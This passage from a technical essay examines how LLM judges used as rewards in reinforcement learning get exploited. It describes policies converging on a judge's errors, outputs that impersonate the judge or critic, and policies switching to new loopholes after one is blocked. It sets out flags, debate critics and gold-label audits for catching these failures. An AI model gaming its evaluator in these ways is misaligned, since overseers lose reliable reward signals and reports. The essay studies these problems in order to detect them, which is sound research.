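On the first task, the faulty programs merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge found the line responsible and described it correctly, but cited it as a reason for a perfect score. On the second task, the judge committed to a solution that accepted badly formed durations. One run ended with programs that averaged 0.99 in the search but passed only 66.7% of the hidden checks, exactly the same as the judge's own solution. The policy had apparently converged on the judge's mistake, which is the copying that the formula above allows. The other run mostly recovered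 and ended at 95.8%.

The success on intervals looks fragile, because the judge solved that task in only one of three attempts. It committed to a single solution before the search began, and that solution was correct, according to Gozel's log. Another draw could have given it a solution with the same bug it had been praising.

The judge's own attempts at the task suggest another use for inconsistency. It approved nearly every program with the bug, but only one of its three solutions was right. A developer could have the judge solve a task several times, run the solutions on the same inputs, and treat different outputs as a warning not to rely on its verdicts, even when they are consistent. This check would miss the error if the judge makes the same mistake every time, as it may have done with durations.

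A larger judge isn't necessarily safer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task in all three attempts, and as an ordinary judge it gave high scores to only 4 faulty programs out of 96. Gozel's evidence comes from very few tasks and runs, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. But Gozel's results agree with Zhou's on the main point, that commitment helps only as far as the judge can do the task.

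### Adding a critic

When a judge can't solve the task reliably, another model can look for mistakes on its behalf. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics against a frozen, weaker judge that could solve about 66% of the problems. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. In a second set-up, the same policy also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge voted and was rewarded with the share of votes against it.

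Without the critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less and less correlated with the truth. By 60% through training, almost every solution contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. With the critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and didn't fall afterwards. This compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the answer key.

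The critic had to be trained alongside the policy, since fixed critics did no better than no critic in preliminary experiments. It also needed a word limit, because without one it won almost every exchange by writing at length. Even with the limit, it seldom conceded late in training and often quibbled over the wording of problems.

This makes a changed verdict after criticism hard to interpret. A critic that always objects could push the judge away from correct verdicts, as the challenges in *Jagged Judges* did. The rise in accuracy shows that the criticism improved the reward on average, but a changed verdict would reliably flag an error only if criticism overturned wrong verdicts much more often than right ones.

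### Conditions for relying on a flag

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward unless the developer adds something to prevent it. If so, the calibrated judge's good record over 100 steps is weak evidence of what would happen after 700 to 1,000 steps, when scores rose sharply in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

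Checking the judge's confidence score or asking it again is therefore most trustworthy after light training, when the policy has had little chance to find the errors the judge makes consistently. After heavier training, the judge needs to be able to solve the problems the policy still fails, and to solve them before it sees the policy's answer. If it can't, a second verdict is useful only if it draws on information the first one lacked, such as the result of running the code or a specific mistake found by a critic.

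## Testing a flag on the trained policy's responses

A flag's recall on ordinary responses may not carry over to a trained policy's responses, and the false-accept rate only sets an upper limit on its recall there. To find out whether the flag still works, a developer has to run it on the trained policy's responses and compare the results with gold labels. Where an answer key exists, this requires little more than extra calls to the judge.

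### The design

Before training starts, the developer fixes the judge (its weights, prompt and sampling temperature), the flag (the number of repeated calls and any rewordings) and the threshold. If one of these changes during the run, a drop in recall could come from that change instead of the policy. The training program saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, starting with the untrained policy. Each checkpoint answers the same held-out prompts. For each response, the judge gives the verdict that counts and the further verdicts that the flag needs, and a gold label determines whether the response is right.

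*Which Loopholes Get Found?* follows most of this design without the repeated calls. Every 10 steps, the policy answered 100 held-out problems twice, and a rule-based checker hidden from the policy graded the answers. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited only when wrong but accepted answers of that kind were at least 5 percentage points above their starting share at two evaluations in a row. Comparing with the starting share matters because judges already make errors before training.

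The test prompts should match the flag's intended use. Yue and Vance's policies had memorized wrong answers to questions they were trained on, so a flag meant to filter training data needs a test on those questions too. The gold labels must stay out of the reward and the judge's prompt. The developer shouldn't use the same labels to choose the flag's threshold and to test the flag.

The results at each checkpoint are the false-accept rate, flag recall, the error rate among accepted responses that were not flagged, and the AUROC of the inconsistency score. This AUROC compares false accepts only with correct responses that the judge accepted, and it counts ties as half.

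The AUROC helps explain a drop in recall. If it has stayed the same, a lower threshold may restore recall but would also flag more correct responses. If it has fallen to 0.5, the score no longer tends to rank false accepts above correct responses. In the earlier worked example, with correct responses at *a* = 0.95, the AUROC falls from 0.75 before training to 0.56 at 1/β = 5.

### Why the flag rate isn't enough

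The share of responses that the flag marks needs no gold labels, so it is tempting to monitor that instead. But it can fall for opposite reasons. In this made-up example, the judge accepts 1,000 responses at each stage, and the flag always marks 10% of the correct ones:

| | Wrong responses | Flagged responses | Share of flagged responses that are wrong | Flag recall | Error rate among unflagged responses |
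|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 400 | 300 | 80% | 60% | 23% |
| After training: better policy | 100 | 150 | 40% | 60% | 4.7% |
| After training: more stable errors | 400 | 150 | 60% | 22.5% | 36% |

The flag rate halves in both cases, although one policy has improved and the other has become harder to check.

Labelling only the flagged responses would be worse. The developer would find that 60% of them were wrong for the policy with more stable errors and 40% for the better policy, so the flag would seem to work better on the policy where it had failed. The developer also couldn't calculate recall, which depends on the errors the flag missed, and counting only the labelled errors would always give a recall of 100%.

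Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that giving the definitive test only to patients with a positive result overstates sensitivity, the medical term for recall. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* works through a hypothetical cancer screening of 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of them have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of them have cancer. Counting only the people with biopsies gives a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91%.

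If the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, there are about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the true sensitivity is about 57%. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on only five cancers found in the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans. With three cancers it would be 69%, and with seven it would be 49%. A developer therefore needs to label a reasonable number of unflagged responses, even if most of them are correct.

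Checking only disagreements between judges has the same drawback. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two LLM judges decided whether AI agents had exploited shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. The researchers collected 31 human labels, mostly on difficult cases and especially on disagreements, and warn that the sample is not random. On 23 labelled cases where the judges agreed, the human label matched theirs only 18 times, so checking only disagreements would have missed the other five.

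### What the training record can reveal

The training record contains far more than flag rates, but Moya and colleagues proved in September 2026 that the judge's errors can't be detected from the record alone.

The proof compares two possible answer keys. Under one, every response the judge accepts is correct, and under the other, some accepted responses are wrong. Suppose the same training program runs under each key with the same random choices. The program picks the same first prompt, the policy writes the same response, and the judge gives the same verdict, so the weights change in the same way. The same holds at every later step. The two runs therefore produce identical records, and a monitor that uses only the record must raise an alarm in both cases or in neither.

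Knowing that errors exist doesn't help to locate them. For any monitor and any accepted response, there is an answer key consistent with the record under which the monitor mislabels that response at least half the time. Moya and colleagues also show that no adjustment to training based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without making correct responses rarer. Ensembles have a similar limit, because their scores cannot reveal an error that all the members share.

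The proof assumes that the judge stays fixed, that it accepts every correct response, and that the record contains no other information about correctness. The monitor still fails without the second assumption, because dropping it only adds possible answer keys. The third matters more in practice. For example, a monitor that can add 5, 8 and 28 has information from outside the record and can tell that 31 is wrong.

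The proof still holds when repeated verdicts are added to the record, because those verdicts don't depend on the gold label either. The developer still has to test whether the judge is less consistent on wrong responses than on correct ones.

Zhu gives an example of how little a reliability statistic can reveal about a judge's errors without gold labels. A standard measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for a judge that got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong and 0.523 for the gold verdicts on the same answers.

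Gold labels for only some responses can greatly improve accuracy. Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace digits according to given rules, with a judge that checked only the last two. After ordinary training, the judge accepted 99.4% of test responses, but only 2.2% were correct. In another run, the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted responses during training and used the results to correct the updates. Accuracy was then 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they checked every accepted response. The model had already learned to produce both correct responses and errors the judge accepted, so the experiment doesn't show how well occasional checks would find a rare error.

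### How many labels the test needs

The number of labels depends mainly on how many false accepts they uncover. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives the usual formula for a medical test, known as Buderer's formula. For a flag, it becomes:

accepted responses needed = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) / (margin² × share of accepted responses that are wrong)

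Suppose recall is near 30% and the developer wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Leaving out the last term, the developer needs 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1², or about 81 false accepts. If 40% of accepted responses are wrong, the developer has to check about 200 of them to find that many. If only 5% are wrong, the developer has to check about 1,600, so testing a flag takes more responses as the policy improves.

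Comparing two checkpoints is less precise than measuring one. With 81 false accepts at each, an observed fall in recall from 66% to 32% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, small enough to establish that recall fell. A fall from 40% to 30% would be too small to establish even with 173 false accepts at each checkpoint, because the margin would be 10 points, as large as the fall itself.

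The formula also assumes independent responses. Several answers to one question often contain the same mistake, so a developer should use many questions and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions. Zhu did this for the judge that gave credit for 10.4% of missing points, and the 95% interval ran from 5.5% to 15.5%. Treating the roughly 800 verdicts on missing points as independent would have given a margin of about 2 percentage points on either side.

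The developer can label flagged and unflagged responses at different rates, as long as the sampling is random and the rates are known. For the policy with more stable errors in the table above, labelling 50 of the 150 flagged responses should find about 30 errors, and labelling 170 of the 850 unflagged responses should find about 62. Multiplying these counts by 3 and 5 respectively gives estimates of 90 and 310 errors, so the estimated recall is 22.5%. This takes 220 labels instead of 1,000.

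*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) works out how to set such rates. Its rule checks more often where the gold label is hard to predict, but gives every case a minimum chance of being checked. That minimum is essential for testing an inconsistency flag, because a rule based only on the judge's apparent uncertainty would seldom check the responses that the judge accepts unanimously, which is where the stable errors are.

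Their simulations also show that old labels are a poor substitute for new ones. When they corrected a judge's verdicts using error rates measured on other agents' work, their estimates of the simulated agents' success rates were off by 7.7 percentage points on average, even with 4,800 labels. Randomly checking 12% of each agent's own work reduced the error to about 2 points.

Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for a developer adding labels until the result looks decisive. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated 95% intervals after every case, up to 3,000 cases, all the intervals contained the true value in only 53.5% of simulations. With confidence sequences, which are designed for repeated checks, this rose to 99.5%, but the intervals were wider. The guarantee applies only to a fixed agent, so each checkpoint needs its own sequence.

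### The hidden-anchor audit

Zhou used a test of this kind, called a hidden-anchor audit, in the self-play experiments. The anchor is a gold label withheld from both the judge and the training process. The policy was trained on questions from the GSM8K training set and audited on the test set. A program extracted each final answer and compared it with the answer key, which never appeared in any prompt.

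The main measurement is the gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy. If the pass rate rises and accuracy doesn't, the judge is accepting more wrong answers. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, which is one minus accuracy.

This ceiling helps in interpreting small gaps. In the main self-play experiment, the ceiling was 79 points and the gap was 73.5. On a harder set of questions, with the policy able to reason normally, the ceiling was only 16 points and the gap was 8.6, about half of the ceiling.

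Zhou also proposes a rough warning score that can be calculated before training by multiplying the starting false-accept rate by the share of answers that are wrong. The score is about 0.51 for the main Qwen3 policy. A Llama policy that judged itself more strictly accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and its gap grew less in training. The score only ranks set-ups by risk and can't replace an audit of each run, since Gemma runs with the same self-play recipe but different random seeds had very different outcomes.

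To test an inconsistency flag, the audit would need repeated verdicts on each accepted answer. Zhou's published rates imply nearly 700 false accepts on the full test set before self-play and more than 900 after. With 900 false accepts, a recall near 30% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The answer key already provides the gold labels, so measuring recall before and after self-play would take only a few thousand more calls to a small judge.

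### Errors in the gold labels

Gold labels also contain mistakes, and the kind of mistake determines whether the result is too high or too low. Suppose a judge accepts 1,000 responses, of which 100 are wrong, and the flag marks 30 of the wrong ones and 90 of the correct ones. The flag's true recall is 30%, and 8% of unflagged responses are wrong.

Now suppose the answer-checking program counts 40 correct responses as wrong, and the flag marks 4 of them. Measured recall falls to 24%, and the measured error rate among unflagged responses rises to 12%, so the flag looks worse than it is. Rule-based checkers can easily reject correct answers in this way. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* compared its checker with human verdicts on 200 responses and found five disagreements, all on correct answers that lacked the required box around the result.

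A model used to supply the labels may instead repeat the judge's mistakes. If it counts 50 of the 70 unflagged errors as correct, along with 5 of the 30 flagged ones, measured recall rises from 30% to 56%. The unflagged error rate appears to be 2.3%, less than a third of its true value. This bias is the more dangerous one because most of the errors it hides are stable. Liu and colleagues had this problem when their gold judge gave high scores to a policy's unjustified refusals.

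In their work on judge ensembles, Afrin and Shihab suggest a way to separate random noise in the reference labels from errors that all the judges share. A developer calculates the judges' errors against each of two references and keeps only the part that varies together, which cancels independent noise. In simulations, this recovered the true error variance almost exactly. It works only if the references' mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors, which is most plausible when the references work differently, such as an answer key and a separate judge. On real mathematics answers, the guarantee was too loose to be useful with 80 pairs of responses, and Afrin and Shihab estimate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs.

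A simpler safeguard is to have people check a random sample of the gold labels. It is most important to include unflagged responses labelled as correct, since any error shared by the judge and the labelling model would be among them.

### Recalibrating on the trained policy's responses

If the old threshold has failed, the developer can choose a new one using labelled responses from the trained policy. This can restore an accurate estimate of how often unflagged verdicts are wrong, but it doesn't necessarily make the flag better at finding errors. After Zhou's main self-play run, at least 71% of the answers that the ordinary judge would accept on five calls in a row were wrong. A developer who recalibrated with a target of at most 5% errors would find that no threshold on those five verdicts was strict enough.

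Recalibration usually changes the scores' values but not their order. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a separate study of judges that state a probability of correctness, Afrin and Shihab (2026) note that any correction that preserves the scores' order leaves AUROC unchanged. If a false accept and a correct response have the same inconsistency score, they will also have the same corrected score. Separating them requires further information, such as the response's length or a verdict from commit-first judging.

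A small amount of new labelled data can still correct the probabilities. Afrin and Shihab tested 13 judges across eight kinds of task, including mathematics, code and summaries. When they fitted a two-constant correction on one task and applied it to another, it did harm in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling is a simpler method that divides the log-odds of each probability by a constant. With a constant of 2, for example, a stated probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81. When they fitted this method to 16 labelled responses from the new task, it did harm in only 9% of cases.

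Temperature scaling could be inadequate after heavy optimization. It moves probabilities towards or away from 0.5 but never across it, so it couldn't correct a judge that was usually wrong when it was 95% confident. The study didn't test responses optimized against the judges, and 16 labels are far too few to estimate flag recall. It also proves that labels from the old task and unlabelled responses from the new one can't guarantee a good correction. Two new tasks can look identical without labels, and any method without such labels will have an average calibration error of at least 25 percentage points on one of them.

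The developer therefore needs to decide for each policy whether the old calibration is still usable. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes checking a small gold-labelled sample of each new policy's responses. If the average gold score differs from the calibrated judge's average prediction, the developer recalibrates or stops making claims about that policy's quality. In the paper's experiment, the calibration held for three of the four new policies. It failed for one designed to be unhelpful, whose gold scores averaged 0.31 lower than predicted. However, that policy hadn't learned to fool the judge, and comparing averages can miss errors that cancel out. The check is useful as a first warning, but it doesn't measure flag recall.

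A new calibration describes only the checkpoint whose responses were labelled. Changing the flag doesn't change the reward, so further training against the same judge still favours the wrong responses that the judge accepts most reliably. The mix of errors can shift quickly. In three runs for *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the policy began to exploit a second pattern 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first, and by step 300 the second had replaced the first. A threshold fitted to the first pattern's errors might have worked for only a few updates.

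Repairing the judge can also leave other errors for the policy to exploit. The researchers repeated four runs with a rule blocking one pattern, and each time the policy exploited a different one. Adding the recalibrated flag to the reward would leave the errors the flag misses, much as a disagreement penalty does in an ensemble. Moya and colleagues warn that even a correction based on accurate gold labels can weaken or reverse as the policy changes, so it needs fresh checks throughout training.

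A developer with an answer key can repeat the test at every checkpoint. This is much harder with human labels. Thirty tests of 200 responses each would take 6,000 labels, or about 730 hours of work at the 7.3 minutes that Feng and colleagues measured for easy comparisons. A developer who can't collect that many labels could test the starting policy, test again whenever the average reward has risen substantially, and save enough labels to test the final checkpoint, whose responses people will use.
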